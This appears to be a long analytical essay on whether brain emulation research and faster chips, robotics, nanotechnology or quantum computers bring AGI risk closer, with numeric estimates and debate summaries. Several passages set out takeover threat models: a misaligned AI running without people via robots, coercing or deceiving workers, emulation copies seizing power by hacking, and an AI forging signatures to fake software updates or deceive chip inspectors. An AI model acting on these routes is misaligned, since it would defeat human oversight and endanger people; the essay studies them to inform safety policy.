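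In the closest attempt so far, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion simple neurons on 14,000 chips in 2024. Simulating five minutes took about ten hours. The researchers had to guess most of the wiring from an MRI scan of one of them, and gave each neuron only 600 synapses, perhaps a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

### Before or after AGI?

Schons expects a good emulation of a fly or a young fish within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. But he says a human emulation could easily take another 20 to 50 years and cost ten times as much. The Allen Institute also expects human emulation to take a few decades.

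These dates are for emulating a generic human brain. Scientists will probably have to combine data from many brains, so Schons doesn't expect the first emulations to have any particular person's memories and personality. Emulating a chosen researcher would take longer.

Emulation is therefore unlikely to come before AGI. If the yearly chance of AGI is 20 percent for ten years and 2 percent after that, as in an earlier example, the chance that AGI has not arrived by 2048 is about 8 percent. Emulation could arrive sooner if spending on it matched what companies now spend on AI, but Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on it.

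AGI could then speed up the research by tracing neurons, planning experiments and writing the simulation, but the physical steps would still take time. Neurons in a dish take one to three months to mature. Scientists would need the first results from those neurons before they could test an emulated mouse, and they would want the mouse to work before they destroyed a human brain to scan it. Scanning a human brain in three months would take 64,000 microscopes instead of 16,000, at a cost of more than $11 billion. The whole project would take six months if the neurons took one month, a single round of mouse tests took two and the human scan took three.

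That is about the shortest plausible time, even with a superintelligence helping, and only if everything works the first time and the microscopes are ready when needed. It will more likely take over a year. Schons also doubts that AI will speed up the whole process as much as the individual parts, because dozens of steps depend on each other. If AGI arrived in 2027 and researchers started at once, the first human emulation would probably not run until 2028 or later. On the fastest forecasts, superintelligence could exist by then.

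Work done before AGI might not much shorten the time needed after AGI to emulate a human brain. Suppose AGI is five years away, the field spends $250 million by then, and all of that work saves one month. A donor who added $100 million, bringing the total to $350 million, would be responsible for about nine days of that month. The one-month saving is a guess, but even if the true figure were ten times higher, the donor's share would be only about three months.

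## Would work on brain emulation reduce the risk or raise it?

Most people who favor brain emulation as protection against AI want to use it for alignment research. An emulation of a careful, decent researcher would start with human values, so nobody would have to work out how to put those values into a machine. Engineers could copy it, run the copies faster than a living brain, and have them work on making AI safe.

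*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses one such plan, which the researcher davidad thinks might produce human emulations before 2040 with unlimited funding. The organiser of the discussion presents emulation as an alternative to slowing AI down or making alignment researchers more productive. People would instead run emulations of the researchers at a faster speed.

The organiser also recalls davidad saying that these emulations might resemble H.M., a patient who could not form new memories. A commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* suggests using many short-lived copies that hand work to each other. The essay's author doubts that copies lasting half an hour could achieve much, but thinks five or ten hours might be enough and a month probably would be. An emulation that stayed accurate for a month would need most of the slow learning rules that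 scientists do not yet know.

### Emulation as a stage on the way

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon argued that emulation would not be a stable end point. If living researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can design it sooner. People could also try changes to an emulated brain and copy any version that worked better. Unless everybody stopped the research, the world would move on to something more powerful.

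Salamon thought that building brain emulations before AGI would probably still improve humanity's chances. Suppose two countries are racing to build AGI and one is four years ahead, as the United States was with the atomic bomb. If the leader had emulations that ran a thousand times as fast as people, they could have 4,000 years of thinking time to design safety measures before the other country caught up.

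The thousandfold speed-up is doubtful. The first emulations would probably run at most about five times as fast as a person, so four years would give each one at most about 20 years of thinking time. Building them would also use up part of the lead.

Salamon was least sure whether anyone could make brain emulation arrive before AI. Emulation needs computers, brain imaging and an understanding of what the images mean, and progress on any of these also helps people who want to build AI modelled on the brain.

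### Bostrom's second transition

Bostrom leans towards developing other kinds of AGI before brain emulation. Eth (2017) explains the reasoning in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*. AI designed from scratch can eventually become more capable than any emulation, because it doesn't have to keep the structure of a human brain. If emulation comes first, humanity has to survive the arrival of emulations and later that of the more powerful AI. Emulations would add little danger if they came after the more powerful AI had arrived and gone well.

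Suppose AGI built by living people has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the arrival of emulations has a 5 percent chance. Getting emulation first is then safer only if the emulations reduce the later risk from AGI to below about 15.8 percent. At that level, the chance of avoiding both catastrophes is 0.95 × (1 − 0.158) ≈ 0.80, the same as if living people built AGI without emulations.

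Eth expects brain emulations to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe overall. They could think faster than living researchers, and people could choose to emulate someone brilliant and ethical. Their arrival might also be fairly safe, because psychiatrists know how to look for dangerous personalities and the brain is too messy to improve quickly. Eth adds that the world already had seven billion human-level minds and none had taken over. That comparison is weakened by the fact that an emulation, unlike a human, could make a thousand copies of itself.

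Bostrom considers AI modelled on the brain (neuromorphic AI) the most dangerous kind. It would be messier than AI designed from scratch, and so harder to align, and it wouldn't have any particular person's compassion. Eth draws safety as a J-shaped curve. As an AI becomes more like a human brain, it gets less safe at first, and much safer only when the copy is nearly complete.

An attempt at emulation could raise the risk by producing neuromorphic AI instead. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent with AI designed from scratch, 10 percent if emulation comes first, and 30 percent with neuromorphic AI. If a push for emulation produced emulations one time in five and neuromorphic AI otherwise, the average risk would be 26 percent. The push would reduce the risk only if it had a better than even chance of producing emulations.

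For this reason, Bostrom suggests it might be better to promote AI designed from scratch, even if emulation is safer. Eth would instead speed up the tools that emulation needs most, such as tiny probes that measure signals inside a living brain. But Eth also says these probes would reveal how neural circuits work, which is what builders of neuromorphic AI want to know.

### Could people trust an emulated person?

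An emulation could have human values and still behave badly. A commenter on the net-harm essay points out that very unequal societies have rarely treated their less powerful members well, and an emulation that could improve itself would create extreme inequality. Salamon warns that a clan of copies of one person could take over by hacking or by outcompeting everyone else.

The risk would depend a lot on whose brains were emulated. Eth hopes ethical researchers would be chosen, but acknowledges that if emulations became cheap workers, the market would select people for profitability. The first volunteers might also be unusually willing to take risks, since the scan would kill them.

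An emulation would be cut off from ordinary human life and could edit its own mind. It might accidentally damage its values while trying to become more intelligent, or gradually stop caring about people who think far more slowly than it does.

People could guard against this by testing each copy, restarting it from a saved state if it began to change, and confining it to a narrow job. Salamon compares such a system to the Panopticon, a prison designed for constant surveillance, and accepts that moral objections might rule it out. It would be a terrible way to treat emulations if they can suffer. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) argues that AI development should avoid both creating systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. The obvious safeguards against dangerous emulations look a lot like mistreatment.

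### The danger of getting only part of the way

The net-harm essay argues that a true human emulation would be well worth these risks, given how dangerous AGI already is, but objects to what the research would produce first.

Scientists will probably produce partial brain emulations before they emulate a whole brain. These are programs that reproduce some of the brain's useful workings without being a person. One might be an accurate long-term model of a single neuron, and another might reproduce a small piece of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Some parts of the brain are much easier to measure than others, so scientists will emulate many parts long before they emulate all of them.

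Partial results from brain emulation research could raise the risk by speeding up AI. If they are powerful, AI companies will want them, and if they aren't, emulation still has a long way to go. A company could take a learning rule from the brain, run it on far more hardware than any brain has, and train the result to do whatever makes money, without copying the parts of the brain that make someone kind. By one account, the same thing has already happened with alignment research, some of which speeded up AI without showing anyone how to align it.

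The author therefore expects emulation research to do harm while between about 5 and 95 percent of the problem is solved, and to bring a benefit only at the end. If success would lower the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points and a stalled project would raise it by one, the research would need at least one chance in 11 of succeeding to avoid raising the risk overall. Most very difficult projects stall, and this one would also have to succeed before AGI arrived by another route.

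Where data about the brain are missing, scientists may use machine learning to adjust a model until it does something useful or imitates the recordings they have. This would make emulation look closer to success, but training keeps any method that scores well, whether or not a brain uses it. The result might behave exactly like a person for 30 seconds and then drift, because it forms memories and concepts differently from a human. It could be very capable, but people would no longer have good grounds for expecting it to share their values, which was the reason for wanting an emulation. AI companies would also have learned from the project how to turn pieces of a brain into a working AI.

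In the discussion of davidad's plan, Lisa Thiergart, a researcher at MIRI, similarly worried that training a large AI model to predict brain activity might produce something powerful but not aligned. Another participant added that such a model could still go wrong in situations unlike those in its training data.

People have suggested several ways to keep brain emulation research from helping AI companies. A project could keep its results secret, but it would need a large staff for many years, and people change jobs and talk. It could copy a brain without trying to understand it, but anyone who can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex. It could model only the fast electrical signals and leave out learning, which would give AI companies less to use, but the emulation would then probably be about as useful as today's language models.

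One commenter would start by emulating flies and mice, and says that an emulated mouse would not become a superintelligence however long it ran. The commenter also sees an advantage over raising human intelligence, which is that ordinary researchers could test an emulated mouse without waiting for children to grow up. The author replies that somebody else could enlarge the emulated mouse's cortex and train it. That would be much harder if intelligence depends on how the parts of a brain fit together, but nobody knows whether it does.

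### Mapping connections without decoding learning

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, agrees that people will probably understand the brain well enough to build AGI before they can emulate anyone. But he still wants to speed up connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons.

Byrnes thinks the cortex and some other large parts of the brain run general learning algorithms. Deeper parts, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, produce innate drives such as hunger and, he believes, the social instincts behind compassion. Someone who understood only the learning algorithms could build an AGI but wouldn't know how to make it care about people, so he wants scientists to understand the drives first. He says nearly all the best neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms now study the learning algorithms.

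A connectome would help much more with understanding the drives than with understanding how the cortex learns. In the cortex, it mostly shows what an animal has learned, like the weights of a trained AI model, and gives only indirect evidence about how the animal learned it. Scientists have also written tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, so another map would add little. The deeper circuits behind the drives are mostly specialised, so researchers have to study each one separately. In the debate under the net-harm essay, Byrnes says there are a few thousand such groups of neurons and that researchers carefully describe about ten a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. Researchers could use a connectome to choose which ones to study first.

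*Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, by Marblestone and Payne, proposes a five-year, $150 million American project to do this in small mammals. It would map the brains of a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole (which forms lasting pairs), a tree shrew (which is territorial) and a naked mole-rat (which lives in unusually cooperative colonies). Comparing the maps might reveal circuits that make animals sociable, and AI developers could try to design training rewards that work in a similar way. But the paper also presents the maps as a template for energy-efficient computer chips, and the project's last year includes a workshop on brain-inspired spin-offs. The project could therefore help the AI developers whom Byrnes hopes to delay.

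The net-harm essay describes connectomes as less worrying than full emulation projects, but says a published mouse connectome would probably make a dangerous partial emulation easier to build. Byrnes replies that copying the brain without understanding it is impractical. He says even the fastest modern computer can't simulate the individual transistors of *Pong*, a 1972 video game, at normal speed. If he is right, AI developers would have to understand the brain's learning rule, and a connectome would help them little with that.

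They also disagree about how to weigh delaying AGI against learning more about alignment. The author would give up a lot of alignment research for a delay. Byrnes doubts that anyone can stop basic AI research everywhere, so he accepts a small chance of speeding it up in return for a better chance of solving alignment. His plan also has a timing problem. In 2023 he thought it was not crazy to hope for a human connectome in the 2030s, but in the later debate he spoke of 2040, or 2050 or later if money was short.

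### Would it bring AI forward by only a day?

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo from 2026, puts a number on the harm. It estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by about a day:

365 days × 0.03 × 0.07 ≈ 0.8 days.

The 0.03 is the estimated share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience. The 0.07 is $100 million divided by the $1 billion to $2 billion that the world spends each year on neuroscience relevant to AI.

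The history of deep learning supports a low share. The memo lists 20 major ideas in the field and finds that neuroscience strongly influenced only two, the neural network itself and a design for processing images. Neuroscience was weakly connected to five more and had no meaningful influence on the other 13, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

But emulation research may help AI developers more than average neuroscience does, because it deliberately looks for the workings that make brains intelligent. If it helped them ten times as much per dollar, $100 million would bring AGI forward by about eight days. One big discovery could also matter more than decades of small ones. The memo considers a 20 percent chance per decade of a discovery that speeds AI up by five years. That averages one year per decade, which raises the 3 percent to 10 percent and, without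 the tenfold assumption, gives a result of about two and a half days.

A larger difficulty is that $100 million is far too little to emulate a human brain. The net-harm essay is about research that comes close to emulating one, and it attributes neuroscience's small influence on AI so far to the field's limited progress. Both could be right, because a small project might bring AGI forward by a day, while one a thousand times as large might find something we couldn't predict from past experience.

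A day also matters more than it seems, because the memo's estimate of the benefit is even smaller. It gives a 1 percent chance that governments halt AI development and that emulations would be useful if they did. It then gives a 0.3 percent chance that the extra money gets emulations ready before the halt collapses, and assumes that this would lower the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. The benefit is therefore

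0.01 × 0.003 × 0.1 = 0.000003,

or about one chance in 330,000 of preventing a catastrophe.

If an extra year before AGI would lower the risk by one percentage point, losing 0.8 of a day would raise it by about one chance in 48,000, which is seven times the benefit. The harm and the benefit would be equal if an extra year lowered the risk by only about 0.14 of a percentage point. The memo's figures give some support to the view that emulation research does net harm, but the amounts are tiny, and the memo puts the most likely contribution of neuroscience to AI at zero.

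### A few emulations among many AIs

According to the memo, emulations probably wouldn't add much even if they existed. One emulation would need about 20,000 advanced chips, which could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a frontier AI model. One percent of the chips in the memo's forecast for the end of 2027 could run about 50 emulations. At five times human speed, they would do the work of about 250 people, and each hour of that work would cost at least 40 times as much as an hour of a senior expert's time.

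Emulations of fifty extraordinary researchers might still be valuable if alignment research is short of brilliant ideas, but anyone who could afford to make them could hire the researchers themselves for far less.

The better reason to want an emulation is that people might trust it more than an AI. The memo gives reasons to doubt this too. Developers can already see more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person, and they will have spent much more effort testing and aligning the model. They would also find it hard to show that an emulation still had the character of the person they scanned.

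A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggests that an AI could instead study an emulation to learn what people value, which would work even if emulations ran too slowly to do research. The memo's response is that language models already contain a lot of information about human values, and that researchers can interview living people, whereas scanning a brain to emulate it would kill the person.

According to the memo, the case for emulation is strongest if AI development is halted worldwide, because emulations would then have time to mature and wouldn't have to compete with ever better AIs.

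### Has AI outgrown the objection?

AI companies have made enormous progress with very little recent help from brain science. Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect AI to drive much of the coming progress in mapping brains, so AI may now help neuroscience more than neuroscience helps AI. A commenter on the net-harm essay concludes that the worry about partial emulations is mostly moot, because companies will build superintelligence anyway unless governments ban AI research. If governments do ban it, the commenter thinks funding emulation would be the safest next step.

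The essay's reply is that the plan assumes emulations could do something AIs can't, such as quickly making themselves more intelligent. If so, the project would probably reproduce that ability on a computer before it had emulated a complete person, and AI companies could copy it. A ban on AI would not remove the problem, because emulation research would keep producing ideas that could undermine the ban.

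This reply doesn't cover an emulation that is easier to trust than existing AIs but no more capable. The steps towards it might give AI companies nothing new, but its cost would be a serious objection because it could do no more than existing AIs.

Investors still think AI developers can learn from the brain. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) describes a company that wants to build brain-inspired AI that is much cheaper to power. Flourish says a server's graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain to process information. Even if brain science didn't make AI more intelligent, it could let companies run far more AI on the same amount of electricity.

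AI's progress has weakened both the case for emulation research and the case against it, because the research will probably make little difference if AGI arrives in the next few years. If AGI takes decades, emulations could matter, but that is also when partial emulations would be most dangerous. If AI had stalled because its methods lacked something important, the brain would be an obvious place to look for it. An efficient learning rule from the brain could also undermine a treaty on large training runs, as any better algorithm could.

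### Preserving brains for later revival

Brain preservation might weaken one argument for hurrying to build superintelligence, which is that it could save people who would otherwise die of disease. Doctors would use chemicals and cold to preserve a person's brain before it decayed, then store it until somebody could repair or emulate it, which would give the dying another chance to be saved.

Nobody has revived a person this way. In surveys, neuroscientists gave a median 40 percent chance that a well-preserved brain would keep its long-term memories, and doctors typically gave a 25 percent chance that anyone could ever revive such a patient.

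A simple calculation by Bostrom shows how preservation might change the decision. Suppose people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 if an aligned one ends ageing and disease. Someone who wanted only to live as long as possible should accept any risk of being killed by AI below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. Bostrom was exploring this argument, not recommending the policy.

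If preservation offers a 25 percent chance of another 1,400 years, a person who waits can expect 40 + 0.25 × 1,400 = 390 years. The highest acceptable risk falls to about 72 percent, so someone who thinks the real risk is 10 percent would still want to go ahead. The calculation may have no effect on the leaders of AI companies, since most are middle-aged and have other motives, such as money and power.

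The figure of 72 percent also assumes that somebody will be there to revive the preserved. A commenter on the net-harm essay, who is interested in emulation mainly as a way to revive people, expects it to come after the most dangerous changes in AI, or never if humanity doesn't survive them. If revival needs superintelligence and the risk of building it is still p, waiting gives

40 + 0.25 × (1 − p) × 1,400 years.

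The highest acceptable risk then goes back up to about 96 percent, so preservation hardly changes the decision. Preservation gives people a much better reason to wait if they use the time to make AI safer or to find a way to revive the dead without superintelligence. An AI that killed everyone would leave nobody to look after the stored brains, and an AI that took control without killing anyone would decide whether to revive them.

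## Which other technologies bring the danger closer?

Speeding up chips, or the supply of memory and electricity they need, would probably bring AGI closer. Computing power accounts for far more of AI's progress than brain science, which contributes perhaps 3 percent on the memo's estimate. Some other technologies matter more for what they would let an AI do once it existed. Robots and molecular manufacturing could give it factories that run without people, and quantum computers could help it break codes.

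### How chips bring AGI closer

A model's abilities depend largely on its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Developers can increase training compute by spending more money or by buying chips that do more operations per dollar. Better algorithms and data let them reach the same ability with less compute. Researchers combine all of this into effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the factor by which better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed.

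Suppose, purely for illustration, that AGI needs 1,000 times the effective compute of today's best models. If performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.4 a year, spending by 2 and software savings by 3, effective compute grows by a factor of 8.4 a year. The time to AGI is then

ln(1,000) ÷ ln(8.4) ≈ 3.2 years.

If chips improved by a factor of 1.6 a year instead, AGI would come about two months sooner.

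Actual growth is faster. In Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), chip performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49 a year and training costs by a factor of 3.5, so training compute grows about fivefold. Software progress is much harder to measure. The usual figure is about threefold a year, but Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The table uses these rates and keeps the invented 1,000.

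| Software progress per year | Time to 1,000 times | If chips improved 1.7 times a year | If chips stopped improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.9 years | 8 weeks sooner | 7 months later |
| 3 times | 2.5 years | 6 weeks sooner | 5 months later |
| 10 times | 1.7 years | 3 weeks sooner | 2 months later |
| 50 times | 1.2 years | 10 days sooner | 5 weeks later |

On these figures, better chips make little difference because spending and software grow much faster. But the table probably understates how much hardware matters, because it treats the three factors as independent.

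More spending speeds up AI only if there are chips to buy. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) says chip production now limits how fast companies can add computing power, and new factories take years to build. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5 times a year, half as fast as that of the largest training runs. Those runs can't keep taking a larger share of the world's chips forever. If their growth also fell to 2.5 times a year, while software improved tenfold a year, a combined 1,000-fold gain would take 2.1 years instead of 1.7. In that case, a new chip factory could speed up AI more than a better chip design.

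Money could also run short. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that the second phase of xAI's Colossus data centre needed nearly $10 billion of hardware. A data centre a thousand times as large would cost at least $10 trillion, and investors are unlikely to risk that much without knowing what it would earn. Chips that did twice as much computation per dollar would halve that cost.

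Hardware may also speed up software progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the transformer needed about 6 times less computing than an older design, the LSTM, in a small training run, and 26 times less in a run 30 times as large. Extrapolating the trend to a run of 10²³ operations, still far smaller than today's largest, gives a saving of more than 20,000 times. That run is five orders of magnitude larger than the experiments, so the figure could be badly wrong. But if the trend is even roughly right, some of what people call software progress comes from using the same few ideas on more chips.

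Memory is another bottleneck. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) cites a forecast that AI would take most of the world's memory production in 2026 and 69 percent in 2027. A memory factory built to make phones cheaper therefore also helps AI companies.

The speed of electricity supply matters more than its price. An H100 chip and its share of the cooling use roughly 1.4 kilowatts. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs 11 cents an hour, about 6 percent of a typical rental price of $2. Halving the price of electricity would make computing only about 3 percent cheaper, but a faster grid connection could bring a whole data centre into use months earlier. Slowing down power supplies to hold back AI would still not be worthwhile, because everyone else needs electricity too, and clean electricity reduces the damage from climate change.

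### Bostrom's case against faster hardware

*Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, summarises why he thought faster hardware was probably bad. The simplest reason is that it leaves less time to prepare. More computing power also lets developers try many designs and keep whatever works, instead of having to understand intelligence well enough to build it. They may then have a powerful AI without knowing why it behaves as it does. This is roughly how companies train models today.

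Cheap hardware would also let small groups build AGI, and Bostrom expected them to care less about safety. Once AGI existed, plentiful chips would let it become powerful more quickly, giving people less time to respond. He saw one possible advantage in that speed, because it would make a single project more likely to get far enough ahead to avoid a contest between several superintelligences.

Bostrom accepted that hardware had helped AI safety somewhat, since personal computers and the internet helped people worried about AI find each other. But he thought existing hardware was good enough for most of that. Kenzi Amodei, whose objections appear in the guide, replies that people in the 1800s could have said they had enough machines. Her point has held up fairly well. The chips made since 2014 gave us AI that can prove software secure, which few people expected, though they also gave us AI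 that can break into it.

She also argues that Bostrom may underestimate the danger of waiting. Astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations, so something may usually destroy a civilisation before it spreads through space. A misaligned superintelligence would probably spread visibly too, so it probably isn't what destroys them. If some other danger lies ahead of us, delaying a superintelligence that could protect us is riskier than it seems. But there are other possible reasons why we see no alien civilisations, such as life hardly ever beginning.

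Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, tried to quantify this trade-off. At a 2008 conference, the median participant gave a 19 percent chance of human extinction by 2100, including 5 percentage points from AI. If the other dangers are spread evenly over the years from 2015 and a safe AI would end them, getting AI a year sooner reduces the total risk by about 0.16 points. If 20 more years of safety research would halve the risk from AI, to 2.5 percent, losing one of those years adds 0.125 points, so going faster is slightly safer. If the risk from AI were 10 percent and ten years of research would halve it, losing a year would add 0.5 points, and going slower would be much safer.

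The case for slowing hardware progress also depends on whose interests count. When Bostrom argues against speeding it up, he gives weight to all the people who might live in the future. Someone who counts only people alive now, as Bostrom does in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), has much less reason to slow chip development.

### Could holding back create a sudden jump?

People who oppose slowing AI often warn of a hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines this as having enough hardware to run many powerful AIs by the time somebody writes the software for one. If governments paused AI development for five years while chips kept improving, companies could train far larger models as soon as the pause ended, and society would face several years of progress at once.

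Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar argument for building AGI soon. In a 2023 essay quoted in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, he wrote that short timelines were more likely to lead to a slow takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang". *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls this an excuse, because Altman then rushed to build far more hardware.

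The supplement also argues that racing ahead wouldn't prevent an overhang. An AI that needed much of the world's computing power might soon discover better algorithms and chip designs. These could lead to a thousand AIs that were smarter than people and thought thousands of times faster. Training also takes far more chips than running the finished model. A commenter on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* guesses that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train but could run on eight. On those figures, the same chips could have run about 1,250 copies when training ended.

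The overhang argument applies to pausing AI while chips keep improving, so it gives little reason to keep speeding up the chips themselves. AI Impacts points out that making computing more expensive clearly doesn't create an overhang. If governments restricted chip development and later lifted the restrictions, factories would still need years to make better chips. A jump would more likely come from software that people had improved in the meantime and could run on the new chips as they arrived.

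A commenter on *Against argument from overhang risk* expects that during a three-year pause on large training runs, chips would improve 64 times, algorithms would improve 64 times and budgets would grow 8 times. The first training run after the pause would then have about 32,000 times the effective compute of the last one before it. The chip figure is far too high. At Epoch AI's rate, performance per dollar would improve only 3.3 times in three years. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, the total would still be about 26,000 times, but they would probably improve more slowly if nobody could test them in large training runs. A pause that also restricted research into algorithms would prevent most of the increase.

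The essay replies that a pause would also reduce investment in chips, since AI companies are among the largest buyers. Some commenters doubt this, because people would still want chips for games and for running existing models. Their case has grown stronger since the essay appeared. Second Thoughts reports that even four-year-old H100s have become more expensive to rent, because AI agents use so much computing. Companies would therefore keep buying chips during a pause on training, though perhaps not as many.

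History offers little evidence that technologies jump ahead suddenly after a pause. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* describes a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside event caused a pause and rapid catching up followed. The closest case was the land speed record, which stalled in 1939 because of the Second World War. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime, and when someone put one in a car in 1963, the record rose quickly for two years but did not fully return to the old trend. The essay suggests that bans usually last longer than planned, and that investors and talented people move elsewhere. This evidence is reassuring but not decisive, because none of those technologies attracted anything like the money that companies now spend on AI.

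Faster chips could also make a pause harder to enforce. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two rival powers that agree to pause when one is six months behind the other. At the start of the pause, the power that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. After two years of growth in computing power, it would need only 5.7 months, so inspectors would have about half as long to detect the work.

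The same growth could help a company that obeyed the rules. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a world in which computing power quadruples every year and a company normally uses half of its share to make AI more capable. If the company first spends a year on safety, it can then develop AI at the original pace with only an eighth of its computing power and use much of the rest for more safety research. This works only if somebody makes the company use the extra computing power that way.

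### Can anyone slow down chips?

Advanced chips are one of the easiest technologies to slow, because so few companies make them or the machines that print them. The United States has already held China back with export controls. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in December that Nvidia's H200, by then a generation old, was still about 30 percent more powerful than China's best chip. It expected American firms to make at least 50 times as much AI computing power as Chinese firms in 2026. However, Second Thoughts says that many Chinese data centres use chips smuggled past the controls.

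Holding back everyone would be much harder politically. America limits China's chips partly to stay ahead, so it has little wish to limit its own. Rodriguez and Cox describe a scenario in which countries limit growth to one doubling a year and trade permits for computing power. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article VI AI chip production monitoring* discusses a complete ban on new AI chips, but favors letting production continue under supervision because the chips have many good uses, including in medicine, science and AI safety research. A ban might become the better choice if inspectors couldn't stop smuggling.

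One reason not to wait until a dangerous AI exists is that, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), inspectors would then have to monitor what people ran on their chips as well as what they trained, which might be prohibitively difficult. Every chip sold before then would add to the number they had to monitor.

### Could an AI manage without people?

If a misaligned AI killed everyone today, most power grids would probably fail within days or weeks, because power stations need fuel, operators and repairs. The AI's chips could last much longer. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work about 220 times in 54 days. If every fault had destroyed a chip, about 9 percent would have failed in a year, and roughly half would still work after seven years if they had power and cooling. An AI with its own solar panels and batteries might therefore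 survive for years, but it couldn't replace its chips without a supply chain that now employs huge numbers of people.

Robots could remove that limit. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, or one for about every 750 human workers. Most are arms that repeat one task behind a safety fence. Humanoid robots could use tools and buildings made for people, but manufacturers shipped only roughly ten thousand in 2025.

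Suppose an AI needed 10 million humanoid robots (an invented figure) to keep power stations, mines and chip factories running. If manufacturers made 10,000 in the first year and doubled their output every year, they would reach that total in ten years. If output quadrupled every year because robots were building more robots, it would take about six. A superintelligence might get there much sooner by converting car factories to make robots.

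An AI could take power without robots by paying, deceiving or threatening people to get them to work for it. But as long as it needs human workers, it has a reason to keep many of them alive, and they could refuse to work or sabotage the machines. Widespread robots would weaken that protection against extinction. They would have less effect on the chance that people permanently lose control.

Slowing robotics would delay large benefits, because robots could do dangerous jobs, look after old people and help to build the factories that protective technologies need. It would also be difficult, because many companies in many countries make robots. Second Thoughts notes that China has a commanding lead in motors, batteries and other parts, so American limits alone would achieve little. Governments could more easily require safer designs. They could require every robot to have an off switch that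 software can't override, and bar manufacturers from updating a whole fleet at once, so that an AI that broke into a manufacturer's computers would not immediately control all its robots.

In 2015, a member of the *Superintelligence* reading group suggested speeding up robotics because impressive robots would make the public take AI more seriously while posing little risk themselves. Chatbots have since done much to make the public take AI more seriously, and a robot is no longer low-risk if a capable AI can control it.

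### Building things molecule by molecule

Molecular manufacturing would be a more extreme way for an AI to do without people. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, proposed in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that tiny machines could build almost anything by placing molecules precisely. Some of these machines could build copies of themselves. If one gram of these machines doubled every day and never ran out of energy or materials, it would become a million tonnes in 40 days. An AI with a small laboratory could then build its own industry before anyone noticed.

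Scientists disagree about whether such machines are possible. Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued that mechanical fingers would be too fat to handle individual atoms and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that his designs didn't need such fingers, and pointed to ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins, as proof that molecular machines can assemble complicated products.

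Progress since then has been slow. In 1989 scientists at IBM spelled the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. In 2006 Paul Rothemund showed how to fold DNA into chosen shapes. In 2013 David Leigh's laboratory in Manchester made an artificial machine that joined amino acids in a set order. It took about 12 hours to add each one, whereas a ribosome can add more than ten a second. Nobody has built a machine that can make a wide range of products, let alone one that can copy itself.

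Forethought lists nanotechnology among the destructive technologies that rapid AI progress might bring, and a superintelligence could perhaps develop it far faster than people have. If so, slowing nanotechnology research now would protect us only by leaving the AI more to work out. Funders could easily decline to pay for self-copying machines, since there is no market for them yet. Slowing the chemistry and DNA research that nanotechnology builds on would be much harder and would hold back new medicines and materials.

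### What would quantum computers change?

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. This lets it solve a few kinds of problem in far fewer steps than a conventional computer. Training AI doesn't appear to be one of them. It consists mostly of ordinary multiplication on enormous amounts of data, which would be slow to load into a quantum computer.

Quantum computers could also search through possibilities in about the square root of the usual number of steps, but each step would take much longer. Suppose an ordinary chip does 10¹⁵ steps a second and an error-corrected quantum computer does 10,000. The quantum computer would be faster only on searches that take the chip more than 10²² steps, or nearly four months. Against 1,000 chips, it would be faster only on searches that take them more than about 300 years. For now, quantum computers are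 unlikely to bring AGI much closer, though much faster ones or a better algorithm could change this.

The threat to encryption is more serious. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum method for factoring large numbers, which would break RSA encryption. A similar method would break the other main kind of public-key encryption, but shared-key encryption with long keys would remain safe. In 2019 researchers estimated that breaking a 2048-bit RSA key would take about 20 million qubits. In 2025 Craig Gidney of Google cut the estimate to less than a million qubits running for under a week. The largest machines that year had at most a few thousand qubits, and most of those could not yet do long calculations reliably.

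A misaligned AI with access to such a computer could read messages recorded years earlier. It could also forge digital signatures, which would let it pass off its own program as a software update or send inspectors false reports about what a chip was doing.

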